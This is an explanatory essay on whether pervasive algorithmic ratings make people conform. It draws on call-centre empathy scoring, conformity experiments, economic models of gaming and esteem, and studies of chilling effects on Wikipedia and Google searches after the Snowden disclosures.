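# Do pervasive algorithmic ratings make people behave more conformingly?

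## What counts as a rating and what counts as conforming

An algorithmic rating is a score, grade or rank that software computes from records of a person's conduct and that others use to decide how to treat that person. Lenders set loan terms using the most familiar kind, the credit score, which is computed from a borrower's history. Ride-hailing apps average the stars that passengers give drivers. *Automatic for the Bosses*, a Real Life essay from the COVID-19 pandemic, said Uber drivers faced "deactivation" once their average fell below 4.6 out of 5. Call centres score how their staff sound, and job applicants may be judged similarly. Hogg (2024), in *British unions want new law to stop firms from using AI*, reported a warning from Britain's largest trade union group about hiring software that judges facial expressions and tone of voice. In some Chinese cities the local government rates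 residents. *Assessing China's “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), describes a place it calls Meritown, where every adult starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses them under 389 rules.

Writers on pervasive algorithmic ratings tend to use "conformity" for three different outcomes: rated people come to behave more alike, more cautiously, or closer to what the rater wants. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

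### Rating, monitoring and legibility

Monitoring means recording what a person does, whether or not anyone computes a score from the record. Evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights gave the example of closed-circuit television, which a firm may run without any algorithm, for security or to know who is in the building. Ratings can also exist with very little monitoring. A passenger can give a taxi ride three stars without anyone recording the ride, and the driver's average is still a rating.

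Legibility is how far an outside party can read, compare and count a person's conduct. A lorry driver's hours at the wheel are highly legible, because a device logs them and an inspector can check them against the legal limit without ranking anybody. Telephone calls were for decades easy to record but hard to read in bulk. *The robots are here, they're working in management*, a 2020 article by the reporter Josh Dzieza reprinted by Basic Income Today, describes how this changed for a worker he calls Angela. When she left an insurance call centre in 2015, she was already monitored by software that tracked the number and length of her calls, and by managers who sometimes listened in. When she returned to the industry about four years later, software from a company called Voci also turned the sound of her voice into a score for her emotions.

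### Five responses to one score

Genesys, which makes call-centre software, publishes the formula behind its empathy score in a help page, *Understand agent empathy analysis*. The software sorts each of the worker's phrases into empathetic, neutral or unhelpful and then computes:

Empathy score = 100 × (empathetic − unhelpful) / (empathetic + unhelpful)

Two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones give a score of −20. Neutral phrases are not counted. The uses Genesys suggests include coaching and rewarding high scorers to "motivate others to emulate their approach". Suppose a worker learns that her employer has turned on this scoring.

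She might comply, which means doing more of what a score openly rewards because of the reward. For example, she might acknowledge callers' troubles more often than she used to because that raises her score. This need not make her more like her colleagues. If they all add the same amount of sympathy, the differences between them stay the same.

Conformity is moving towards what one believes to be normal or approved, so that people become more alike. A score may give people very little help in forming that belief. Voci's software kept marking Angela down for negative emotion, although her human managers had earlier praised her empathetic manner, and nobody could tell her exactly why her scores were low. Her best guess was that the software was penalising her fast, loud speech, her silences and her expressions of concern. Angela and everyone on her floor would be conforming if they slowed down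 and brightened their voices to match an ideal that none of them had seen written down.

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from something lawful because they fear how others will see it or use it. One of Genesys's sample unhelpful phrases is "There is nothing we can do." Sometimes that is true, and a worker who stops saying it is holding back an honest and permitted statement. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney regards chilling as a form of conformity, but it deserves a separate name, if only because researchers looking for it have to detect what people did not do.

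Gaming means raising the score without changing the conduct it is meant to measure. The formula makes this easy. A worker who has used two empathetic phrases and three unhelpful ones can raise the score from −20 to +50 by adding seven stock apologies, even though the three unhelpful phrases are still in the call. Dzieza quotes a worker who claimed to meet the empathy metrics just by saying "sorry" a lot. Gaming also happens outside call centres. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) interviewed a marketing coordinator whose colleague, after finishing her work, clicked at random on the screen so that the tracking app would register activity.

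Last, she might withdraw, which means escaping a score by leaving, doing less or not applying. A customer-support worker told Sum and colleagues that software had wrongly flagged her as angry three times in one call. She also left a job over surveillance, though the reason she gave was that her employer could look into her computer and calls without warning, not the anger flags.

Some real cases fit more than one category. Several workers in the same study skipped toilet breaks or drinks of water for fear of missing a productivity standard, so they were both complying with a target and holding back from something allowed. The evidence is also anecdotal. Sum and colleagues read 200 Reddit posts and interviewed ten people, some of whom answered an advertisement about surveillance, and Dzieza spoke to just over twenty workers. This is enough to show that the responses occur, but not how common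 each one is.

### Conforming to be right and conforming to be accepted

The psychologist Solomon Asch described the standard laboratory demonstration of conformity in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). He seated one unsuspecting student among six to eight accomplices and asked everyone in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students Asch tested accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, whereas people matching the lines in ordinary circumstances err less than 1% of the time.

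Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents made little further difference. Having one partner who answered truthfully cut the errors to a quarter.

The students also varied widely around the average. About a quarter never yielded, while some went along nearly every time, and individuals were highly consistent from trial to trial. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists retell their classic studies, objects that the usual account stresses the yielding, although roughly 68% of the answers on the critical trials were independent. Group pressure also made the students differ more from one another. Alone, nearly all of them would have given the same, correct answers, but under pressure some held out and others gave way. Those who yielded did move towards the majority, so whether people in Asch's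 room became more alike depends on whether one compares the students with the majority or with each other.

The basic result has held up, though the effect is a little smaller on average. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political statements, such as whether trade unions should have more power, the conformity rate was 38%. An earlier analysis they cite found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. None of these figures carries over directly to ratings, because a rating usually rewards the approved answer, whereas Franzen and Mader paid people to resist the group.

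Some of Asch's students who yielded told him they had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil his results. Deutsch and Gerard named these two motives in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality, and normative influence is going along to meet others' expectations.

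To separate these, Deutsch and Gerard ran variants of Asch's task on 101 students, each of whom faced 24 trials with a wrong majority. Students who answered face to face, without first writing down their own answer, averaged 7.08 socially influenced errors. Those who answered by pressing buttons behind partitions averaged 5.92. The gap probably understates the effect of anonymity, since many students did not realise that the others could not identify them. The experimenters told some anonymous students that they were a group and that the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as the other anonymous students, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen said, unprompted, that they felt an obligation to the other members.

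A rating can make people conform by changing what they believe or by giving them a reason to comply. A call-centre worker with a poor empathy score may decide that she really does sound cold, or she may think the score is nonsense and put on warmth because her job depends on it. She would sound the same on scored calls in either case, but one would expect her to keep the new manner on unscored calls only if she believed the score.

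### Taking an AI's advice is a different matter

A separate line of research, some of it also called algorithmic conformity, asks whether people adopt an AI's opinion when it offers one. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people. Some heard six accomplices on a video call give answers that went against the usual moral view. Others heard the same answers from what they thought was an AI but was actually a hidden operator playing recordings. The supposed AI swayed people about as much as the human majority did when it added a sentence or two of justification, and less when it gave only its answers.

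Nobody in that experiment received a score, and the machine had no control over what happened to anyone afterwards. Deutsch and Gerard anticipated this difference when they wrote that a person may well change their mind if a trusted measuring instrument contradicts their judgement of two lines, but that one could hardly call the influence normative. A rater judges an answer the person has already given, rather than supplying one as an adviser does, so the person has to guess in advance what will be rated well.

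Some products do both at once. Cogito's software listens to calls and prompts workers to express empathy. One worker in Dzieza's article, busy with forms and only half listening, kept obeying the prompts and saying "I'm sorry" to a puzzled caller who had been laughing with joy over the birth of a child. It is hard to tell whether such a worker trusts the prompt or fears the consequences of ignoring it, and a study of this kind of system would have to find out.

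### What a study has to measure

Spread is how much people differ from one another on a behaviour, and researchers usually measure it by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. To claim that ratings make people more alike is to claim that ratings reduce spread. The invented figures below show why the average can't be used to test that claim.

| What happens | Empathetic phrases per call, worker by worker | Average | Standard deviation |
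|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Everyone adds three | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 9 | 2.8 |
| Everyone settles near nine | 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10 | 9 | 0.7 |
| The keenest pull ahead | 2, 5, 9, 13, 16 | 9 | 5.1 |
| The two lowest leave and nobody changes | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 1.6 |

A workforce can average nine whether its members' behavior has become more alike or less alike, and in formal models, which of these happens depends on how the score is built. The spread of scores is not an adequate measure of conformity either. Under the Genesys formula, a call with no unhelpful phrases earns 100 whether it has one empathetic phrase or thirty, so a whole team could score at the top of the scale while its members handled callers quite differently.

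The last row of the table shows selection. The average has risen and the spread has fallen, as they would if people had conformed, but no worker behaves differently. A man who worked in an Amazon warehouse in Florida, where low performers lost their jobs, told Dzieza that he estimated he had started with 75 others and was the only one left when his back gave out. Workers in such a warehouse might well be faster than those in an unrated one even if no individual had ever sped up. People who dislike being scored may also never apply. To separate selection from a change in behaviour, a researcher has to follow the same people from before the rating began, keep track of those who leave, or, best of all, assign the rating at random.

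Ratings might also change conduct that isn't scored, and the larger fears about rated societies concern this spillover. More apologies on recorded calls do not show that a worker has become more guarded in the canteen or online. The side effects that do appear can be perverse. Angela attributed her silences to another metric, meant to keep workers from putting callers on hold, so trying to satisfy that metric may have lowered her emotion score. A study that recorded only hold times would have missed any such drop. The warehouse worker found that his rate dropped when he bent his knees to lift, as one supervisor advised, and another supervisor then told him to speed up. If a study recorded only items per hour, it would have counted his more careful lifting as a decline.

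Most studies of rated people report only a change in the average of the scored behaviour. This can show that a rating changed people's behaviour, but finding out whether it made them more alike requires a standard deviation, a full distribution or records for each individual.

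## How the design of a score determines whether people become alike

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a circular prison called the panopticon. Cells lined the outer wall, and an inspector in a central tower could see into any of them without the prisoners seeing him. Since prisoners couldn't tell when the inspector was looking, Bentham expected them to behave as if they were always being watched. He thought the same plan would suit factories, schools and hospitals.

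In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault based a general account of modern institutions on this design. He argued that people who know someone may be watching them start to discipline themselves, so the institution rarely needs force. Many fears about rated societies start from this argument. If he was right, watched people will adjust their conduct towards whatever they think the watcher approves of. Bentham's prisoners would have known the rules, but Angela, the call-centre worker, had to guess what her emotion score rewarded. Foucault also thought that measuring people against a norm pushes them towards one standard while marking the gaps between them. A small model shows when a score narrows those gaps and when it doesn't.

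### Three kinds of score

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Each person has a natural level *t* of some behaviour, the amount they would do if nobody scored them. They choose an actual level *a*, and departing from their natural level reduces their utility by (a − t)²/2. This loss is tiny for small changes but grows quickly for larger ones. The five call-centre workers from the earlier table naturally use 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 empathetic phrases per call, which gives a variance of 8.

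A more-is-better score rises steadily with the behaviour and has no ideal level. If each extra phrase is worth *s* to the worker, she keeps adding phrases until the burden of one more, a − t, equals s, which gives a = t + s. The reward raises every worker's count by the same amount, s, so the variance stays at 8 however large the reward is.

A closer-is-better score is highest at one ideal level, τ, and falls on both sides of it. An example would be software that marks workers down for speaking either too fast or too slowly. If the penalty for missing the ideal is k(a − τ)²/2, where *k* is the weight of the score, the worker does best at

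a = (t + kτ) / (1 + k)

Each worker's new level is a weighted average of her natural level and the ideal, with weights in the ratio 1 to k. Two workers who used to differ by 2 now differ by 2/(1 + k), so the variance shrinks to 1/(1 + k)² of what it was. With k = 1, a variance of 8 falls to 2.

A cutoff score matters only at a threshold, such as the rating below which a platform closes a driver's account. Suppose reaching the threshold *T* is worth *R*. A worker who starts at *t*, below the threshold, moves up only if the effort, (T − t)²/2, is less than R, so she must start within √(2R) of the threshold. With a threshold of 8 and a reward of 2.5, that distance is about 2.2, so only the worker at 6 moves. She now behaves exactly like the worker at 8, but the variance has risen to 8.64 because she has left the middle of the group.

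| Score | What the five choose | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| More is better, s = 1 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Closer is better, τ = 10, k = 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Cutoff at 8, R = 2.5 | 2, 4, 8, 8, 10 | 6.4 | 8.64 |
| Cutoff at 4, R = 2.5 | 4, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.4 | 5.44 |
| Cutoff at 8, R = 20 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 10 | 8.4 | 0.64 |

Whether a cutoff makes people more alike depends on how high it is and how large the reward is for reaching it. A low cutoff raises the lowest scorers and leaves the rest unchanged. A high cutoff can split the group if the reward is modest, but can make people more alike if the reward is very large.

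The model also holds natural levels fixed, which leaves out part of Foucault's claim. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, distinguish between theories in which people conform because of their beliefs, while their tastes stay the same, and theories in which their tastes change. Economists mostly use belief theories. If tastes do change, so that each worker's chosen level becomes her natural level for the next round, the closer-is-better score cuts the variance from 8 to 2 and then to 0.5, and workers stay more alike even after the score is removed. Under the more-is-better score, the average keeps rising but the variance stays the same.

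### When people have to guess the ideal

Everyone in the closer-is-better example knows that the ideal is 10. Drivers who can't see how a platform computes their rating, and applicants facing an AI assessor, may have to guess. If their guesses are unrelated to their natural levels, the variance of what they do is

Var(a) = [Var(t) + k² Var(guesses)] / (1 + k)²

The score still shrinks people's natural differences, but it adds the differences between their guesses. The overall spread increases if the variance of the guesses is more than (1 + 2/k) times the variance of natural levels, which is three times when the weight k is 1.

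For example, suppose the five workers guess ideals of 16, 4, 10, 4 and 16. The guesses average 10, so they are right on average. The workers then choose 9, 4, 8, 6 and 13, and the variance rises from 8 to 9.2. Raising the stakes increases the variance further, because people give up more of their own inclinations to act on their guesses. As k grows, the variance approaches 28.8, the variance of the guesses alone.

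An opaque score makes people more alike only if they make similar guesses about what it rewards. They might guess alike because they trade tips on the same forum or share a stereotype of what the rater likes. They could then converge on an ideal that the rater never intended.

### When some people respond more than others

A more-is-better score leaves the spread of behaviour unchanged only because everyone in the example responds to it equally. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, people differ both in their natural action and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the action that others see. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Credit scoring is one of the paper's applications.

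*Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a companion paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), uses a simple version in which each person's action is their natural level plus the stakes multiplied by their gaming ability. With invented abilities of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 2, the five workers choose 4, 4, 7, 8 and 12 at stakes of 1, a variance of 8.8. At stakes of 3 they choose 8, 4, 9, 8 and 16, a variance of 15.2. The worker who naturally uses two empathetic phrases now looks the same as the one who naturally uses eight. A straight-line prediction from the score would explain 91% of the variation in natural levels at stakes of 1 and 53% at stakes of 3.

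The same formula can produce conformity if the people with the lowest natural levels are the best at gaming. With gaming abilities of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 and stakes of 4, all five workers choose 10 on the measured behaviour, so an employer can no longer learn anything about them from the score.

Frankel and Kartik recommend that a rater who can commit to a rule give the data less weight than it would seem to justify. In their example, a naive rater raises a person's treatment by one unit for each unit of score. People game the rule, the rater re-estimates the weight, and the process settles at 0.7. Committing to a weight of about 0.6 would be more accurate, because people would game less. The rater would have to keep to 0.6 even though the better data would then seem to justify 0.75. A bank in a competitive market can't easily do this alone, because it would be using credit information less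 well than its rivals.

These results depend on people differing in two ways. If they differ in only one, and those with higher natural quality also find it easier to act well, the rater can still tell everyone apart, however hard they try. Frankel and Kartik also treat the extra effort as gaming, with no value in itself. That seems fair for stock apologies, but a driver who brakes more gently to raise a score really is driving differently.

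### Tasks that the score leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a different side effect in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Paying for those tasks draws effort away from the rest if they compete for the same time and attention. Their best-known example is teachers who spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test results. In such cases the employer sometimes does better by paying a flat wage.

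The model has only one worker, so it makes no prediction about how much workers differ from one another. Conformity follows if we also assume that workers used to differ in the unmeasured things they did. One might have coached new colleagues, while another stayed on the line with lonely callers. If a strict score leads both to drop these extras, their unmeasured behaviour becomes more alike, even if their measured behaviour differs as much as before.

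The argument fails when doing one task well also helps with another. A call handler who listens more closely to earn a better empathy score may also solve more callers' problems, in which case rewarding the measured task also improves performance on the unmeasured one. Whether tasks compete or complement each other is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between jobs.

### When the audience judges the person

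In the worked model, people care about the score because of the rewards it brings. They may also care how their conduct makes them look to others. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, showed that this concern can produce a rigid standard of behaviour without anyone setting a target. In his model, people value acting on their own tastes but also value status, which depends on the dispositions others infer from their actions. Nobody conforms if status matters little, but if it matters enough, many people with different tastes behave in exactly the same way.

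*A Theory of Hypocrisy* (Hallman and Spiro, 2022) restates the model in a simpler form that shows why people in the conforming group act exactly alike. People's tastes run from 0, the most admired, to 1, the most despised. Once concern for esteem passes a threshold, everyone with tastes near 0 acts as if they were at 0, while those further away remain visibly different. If someone departs slightly from the norm, observers assume that person is the least admired type in the conforming group. Even a tiny departure therefore loses a person a lot of esteem, so nobody in the group departs. Under the closer-is-better score, by contrast, people move only part of the way to the ideal, and those who started closer to it remain closer.

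Bernheim's result depends on how discomfort grows as people misrepresent themselves more. He assumed, as in the worked model, that small pretences cause little discomfort and that each further step adds more than the last. Hallman and Spiro assume instead that the first step away from honesty causes a lot of discomfort and going further adds little. They point to experiments in which people privately roll a die and are paid by the number they report, where those who lie tend to claim the maximum. Under this assumption, strong concern for esteem produces hypocrisy instead of conformity. Some of the most despised types act exactly like the most admired, and nobody in between goes all the way to the norm. Hallman and Spiro's example is the dispensable office worker who makes a great show of being busy. However much people care about esteem, there is no equilibrium in which they all behave alike.

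What people take to be normal also matters. Bernheim's model can produce subcultures with separate norms, whose members grow more alike while society as a whole may not. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, define conformity as a preference for clusters of common behaviour, whereas earlier models had people moving towards the average. Their model fits data on human decisions better under many conditions, and in its simulations populations often move towards the extremes faster. Among the five workers, if the one at 4 conforms to the one at 2 and the one at 8 conforms to the one at 10, the variance rises from 8 to 12.8.

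### When a reward spoils the credit

In the model in Bénabou and Tirole (2006), *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, observers admire generosity, so people gain by appearing as altruistic as possible rather than by resembling the average. They do good because they care, because they get a reward, or because they want to look good. Observers see only the deed and have to infer the motive.

A reward makes that inference harder. In the simplest case, the weight that observers give to generosity when they interpret a good deed is

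1 / (1 + y² σ²<sub>money</sub> / σ²<sub>generosity</sub>)

where *y* is the size of the reward and the two variances measure how much people differ in their taste for money and in their generosity. If the variances are equal, the weight is 1 with no reward, one half when y is 1, and one fifth when y is 2. The loss of credit can outweigh the reward itself, so that people do less good than before. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson on the willingness of 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% were willing without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%.

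The model gives little reason to expect people to do more similar amounts of good. When everyone cares equally about their image, that concern raises everyone's contribution by the same amount, as does a more-is-better score. A reward makes contributions depend on people's greed as well as their generosity, so contributions vary more if the two traits are unrelated.

Conformity does appear when people choose only whether to take part. If only a few people are very ungenerous, abstaining marks a person as one of them. As more people join, the remaining abstainers look worse, and the pressure on them grows. If people care enough about their image, there can be one stable outcome in which everybody takes part and another in which nobody does. If instead only a few people are unusually generous, taking part makes a person stand out, and the credit for it fades as others join. Bénabou and Tirole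 therefore expect behaviours like crime to vary more from place to place than heroism.

They also find that publicity has diminishing effects when some people care more about their image than others, because making everyone's conduct more visible leads observers to suspect that good deeds are for show. At high levels of visibility, the total effect of publicity grows only with the cube root of visibility, so eight times the visibility doubles the effect. This is a reason to doubt that a rating seen by everyone would be vastly more powerful than one seen by a few.

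This matters less for ordinary work than for schemes that award points for volunteering. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge plenty of evidence that incentives raise effort in workplaces, and a driver who already works for money has little reputation for selflessness to lose.

### When one score covers several kinds of conduct

Tirole (2021), in *Digital Dystopia*, considers a government that wants political obedience and controls a score that people consult about each other. Each person decides whether to treat others decently and whether to obey the government. Other people care only about whether someone is decent. The government publishes a single score, which is good only for those who do both, so anyone who wants to look trustworthy has to be politically obedient as well. Private organisations can use the same method. Tirole's example is Booking.com, whose default ranking of hotels takes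 into account whether they pay the company's commission on time.

The scheme works on strangers, because family, friends and close neighbours already know how someone behaves and don't need the score. The government also has to keep out rival scores, since a private firm would leave out the politics and sell people the information they want. It has to make the formula known as well. If the formula were secret, the government would be tempted to mark down dissenters whatever else they did. People would then learn nothing about decency from the score and would stop consulting it.

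When one score covers both selfishness and dissent, a bad mark may mean only that someone is a dissenter. It therefore carries less shame, and some people stop behaving decently.

Tirole works out one version in which both kinds of conduct vary by degree. His formulas imply that the score raises everyone's obedience by the same amount, so the average rises but the spread stays the same, as with any more-is-better score. Another version can produce complete uniformity. In it, choices are yes-or-no and associating with a dissenter also ruins a person's mark, so people with good marks shun dissenters. If company is valuable enough and nobody hates obeying too much, everybody may obey, even those who dislike it. Under some of the same conditions, however, everybody may dissent. If nobody has a good mark to protect, dissenters lose no friends, and the policy fails completely. Which outcome occurs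 depends on what people expect of each other.

Tirole calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction and does not claim that governments or platforms have already done this on a large scale. The model assumes that the state records conduct accurately, that people understand how it computes the score, and that strangers look up each other's scores and treat each other differently because of them. If strangers did not do this and a bad score carried no other penalties, people would gain nothing from political obedience.

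## Chilling: holding back from lawful behaviour when watched

In the models above, people know or guess how a score will affect them. Research on chilling effects mostly concerns people who have no score and know only that someone may be watching. If Foucault was right, that knowledge alone should change what they do.

American courts made the idea prominent in the 1950s, when the Supreme Court used it to strike down overreaching anti-Communist laws. Judges have been less willing to accept that surveillance does harm by itself. In 2013, the Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), calling the feared effects "too speculative" (Penney, 2016, *Chilling Effects*).

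### Fear of a penalty, or falling back on the norm

The usual explanation for chilling is deterrence. People compare the value of speaking or reading with the chance and severity of a penalty, and hold back if the risk seems too high. Vague laws deter more than clear ones because cautious people who can't tell exactly what is illegal avoid some lawful behaviour too. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models this choice formally. In the model, whether someone under perfect surveillance defies the authorities or falls silent depends on how bold they are, and no longer on how much they wanted to dissent.

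Penney considers this account too narrow. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) and a November 2025 book, he argues that people who are unsure how to behave fall back on what they take to be the social norm. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they speak and act more conventionally. In a review of the book, Chen (2026) gives the example of people lining up at a bus stop, although no law requires it. In an interview, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (Hendrix, 2026), Penney listed four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, how personally the threat targets someone, and the power of whoever is behind it.

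Most of these factors would also strengthen deterrence. A powerful watcher who has singled someone out is better placed to punish them, so finding that targeted surveillance has a stronger chilling effect wouldn't favour either theory.

The theories do disagree about people who are sure they won't be punished. Deterrence theory predicts no chill, while Penney's theory allows one as long as people remain unsure what is appropriate. Penney also argues that people instead move towards the norms of the group they identify with, which need not be polite, so someone in a group that admires trolling may become more abusive when watched. As with Bernheim's subcultures, each group could then grow more uniform while society as a whole became more divided.

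This flexibility is also a weakness. If both politeness and abuse can count as conformity, a researcher has to identify the group and its norm in advance, or almost any change in behaviour will count. A clean test would hold the penalty fixed and vary what people believe their group approves of. The best-known field studies of chilling couldn't do that, because they relied on a news event.

### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures

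On 6 June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had been going on for years, but many more people learned about it that month, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

Penney's 2016 article examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles. He chose them by matching the terrorism keywords on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Some were on topics like dirty bombs and suicide attacks, but the list also included Nigeria and pirates. He took monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, 81 million in all, and fitted this equation:

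Views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013

The variable *after* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. β₂ measures the sudden change in views, and β₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

Views fell suddenly by about a third, and the change in trend wasn't statistically significant. But the article on Hamas distorted these results. It drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, the sudden fall was 24%, and views, which had been rising beforehand, kept declining afterwards.

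Anyone could have heard the news, so Penney had no true control group. He therefore ran the same analysis on other sets of articles. The table gives his estimates, with the percentages and later trends calculated from his regressions.

| Articles | Sudden fall, June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism keywords, without Hamas | 24% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
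| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | 26% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
| 26 of the most popular | 7% | −48,000 | +129,000 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

Much of the fall was unrelated to terrorism, since traffic to the whole encyclopedia dropped by 15% at the same time. Penney subtracts that drop and attributes the remaining 10 or 11 percentage points to chilling.

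The security articles are a closer comparison, and they make the effect look smaller. Their views fell by 19%, only 7 points less than those of the most sensitive terrorism articles, and Penney's standard errors are large enough for chance to produce that gap quite easily. He describes the 19% fall as statistically insignificant, although his appendix gives a p-value of 0.01. When he corrects for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next, the falls are 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security articles, a gap of 18 points. The estimate depends a great deal on whether this correction is made.

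There is also little sign that more sensitive articles lost more readers. Penney had 415 people rate the topics from 1 to 5 on how likely reading about them was to cause trouble with the government, and on related worries. Outside the 30 most sensitive articles, the remaining 17 were mostly on topics like Nigeria, Pakistan and nationalism. By his estimates, views of those articles fell by more than a fifth as well. If fear of the government was driving readers away, one would expect a clearer difference between the two groups.

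Penney's findings became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In an expert declaration for the case, Salzberg (2019) objected that a proper control group should have behaved like the terrorism articles before June 2013. The table supports this objection, since traffic to the terrorism articles had been growing while traffic to the infrastructure articles had been shrinking.

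Another problem, pointed out in The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), is that Penney's article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were gradually moving to phones. That could explain why views of the terrorism articles declined while his figures for all of Wikipedia, which included phones, kept rising. The shift to phones is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the terrorism and security articles, unless readers of the terrorism articles switched faster.

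News could instead explain the sudden fall. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, and coverage of Snowden may then have drawn attention away from it. The spikes in traffic to the Hamas article show how strongly news can affect this kind of reading.

### Searching Google after the disclosures

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) had a better design in some respects. It used weekly Google Trends figures for 282 search terms throughout 2013, in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's top searches of 2013 and a list of embarrassing topics suggested by people at a start-up centre. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government, a friend and others.

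Marthews and Tucker then compared how searches for more and less sensitive terms changed after 6 June. They controlled for the usual search level of each term and country, and for differences between weeks. Across the eleven countries, searches for terms rated above average for likelihood of getting someone in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to the rest, on an index that averaged 13. In the United States they fell by 3.3 points.

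The paper describes the overall fall as roughly 10%. Tucker had put the American fall at about 5% when summarising an earlier version in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). Some press coverage reported that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration".

The ratings behind these comparisons were low. Even the Homeland Security terms averaged only 1.62 on a five-point scale for trouble with the government, partly because the list included words like "agriculture". A term could therefore rate above average without being frightening.

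Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 using the same date in June and found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. They also found a drop when they looked only at the five weeks before and after the disclosures. Their check on news coverage is less reassuring. Adding the number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week didn't change the results, but this can account only for a general rise or fall in searching, not for news that drew people away from sensitive topics in particular. For the United States alone, the measure added nothing because the weekly adjustments already accounted for it.

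The choice of neutral terms may also have biased the comparison. Google compiled its list of top searches in December 2013, so it may have favoured topics that surged in the second half of the year. This would make the fall in searches for sensitive terms look larger by comparison, and the 2012 test couldn't detect it because those topics had not yet surged. But it can't fully explain the result, since searches for the sensitive terms fell on Google's index itself, not just relative to the neutral terms.

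A modest chilling effect in 2013 is more likely than not, because the two studies used different data and both found the expected fall. I would put little weight on any particular percentage.

### How long it lasted

Penney suggested that the effect on Wikipedia might be long-term or even permanent, but acknowledged that his data ended in August 2014. Salzberg extended the data to 2018 and found no long-term decline from the levels before June 2013. This is evidence against a lasting loss of readers, but it doesn't show how many readers there would have been without the disclosures.

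In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Preibusch used data from Microsoft's search engine and other sources from May 2013 to January 2014 to look for signs that Americans had started to protect their privacy after Snowden's disclosures. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% but returned to their old level by the fifth week. Use of Tor, software that hides a person's location and browsing, grew by at most 10%, or about 15,000 people. The birth of a British prince that July had a far larger effect on searches than the disclosures did, even though news coverage of surveillance continued for months.

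Preibusch's results don't directly contradict the other studies, because someone who avoids looking up dirty bombs doesn't need Tor, and avoiding an article takes less effort than installing software. But his results do make it harder to believe that a large part of the public stayed afraid for long.

Penney told Hendrix that he and the legal scholar Danielle Citron had since found the same type of evidence, a chilling effect in Google searches and Wikipedia traffic after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The decision led to new criminal penalties and restrictions on abortion, so ordinary deterrence could account for much of the change.

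### Which theory the Snowden studies support

Penney argues that deterrence can't explain his findings, since reading an encyclopedia is legal and hardly anyone expected to be arrested for it. His raters put the chance of trouble with the government at 1.95 out of 5 on average. But most people gain so little from reading about a dirty bomb that even a remote fear of trouble could outweigh the benefit, which is all that deterrence requires.

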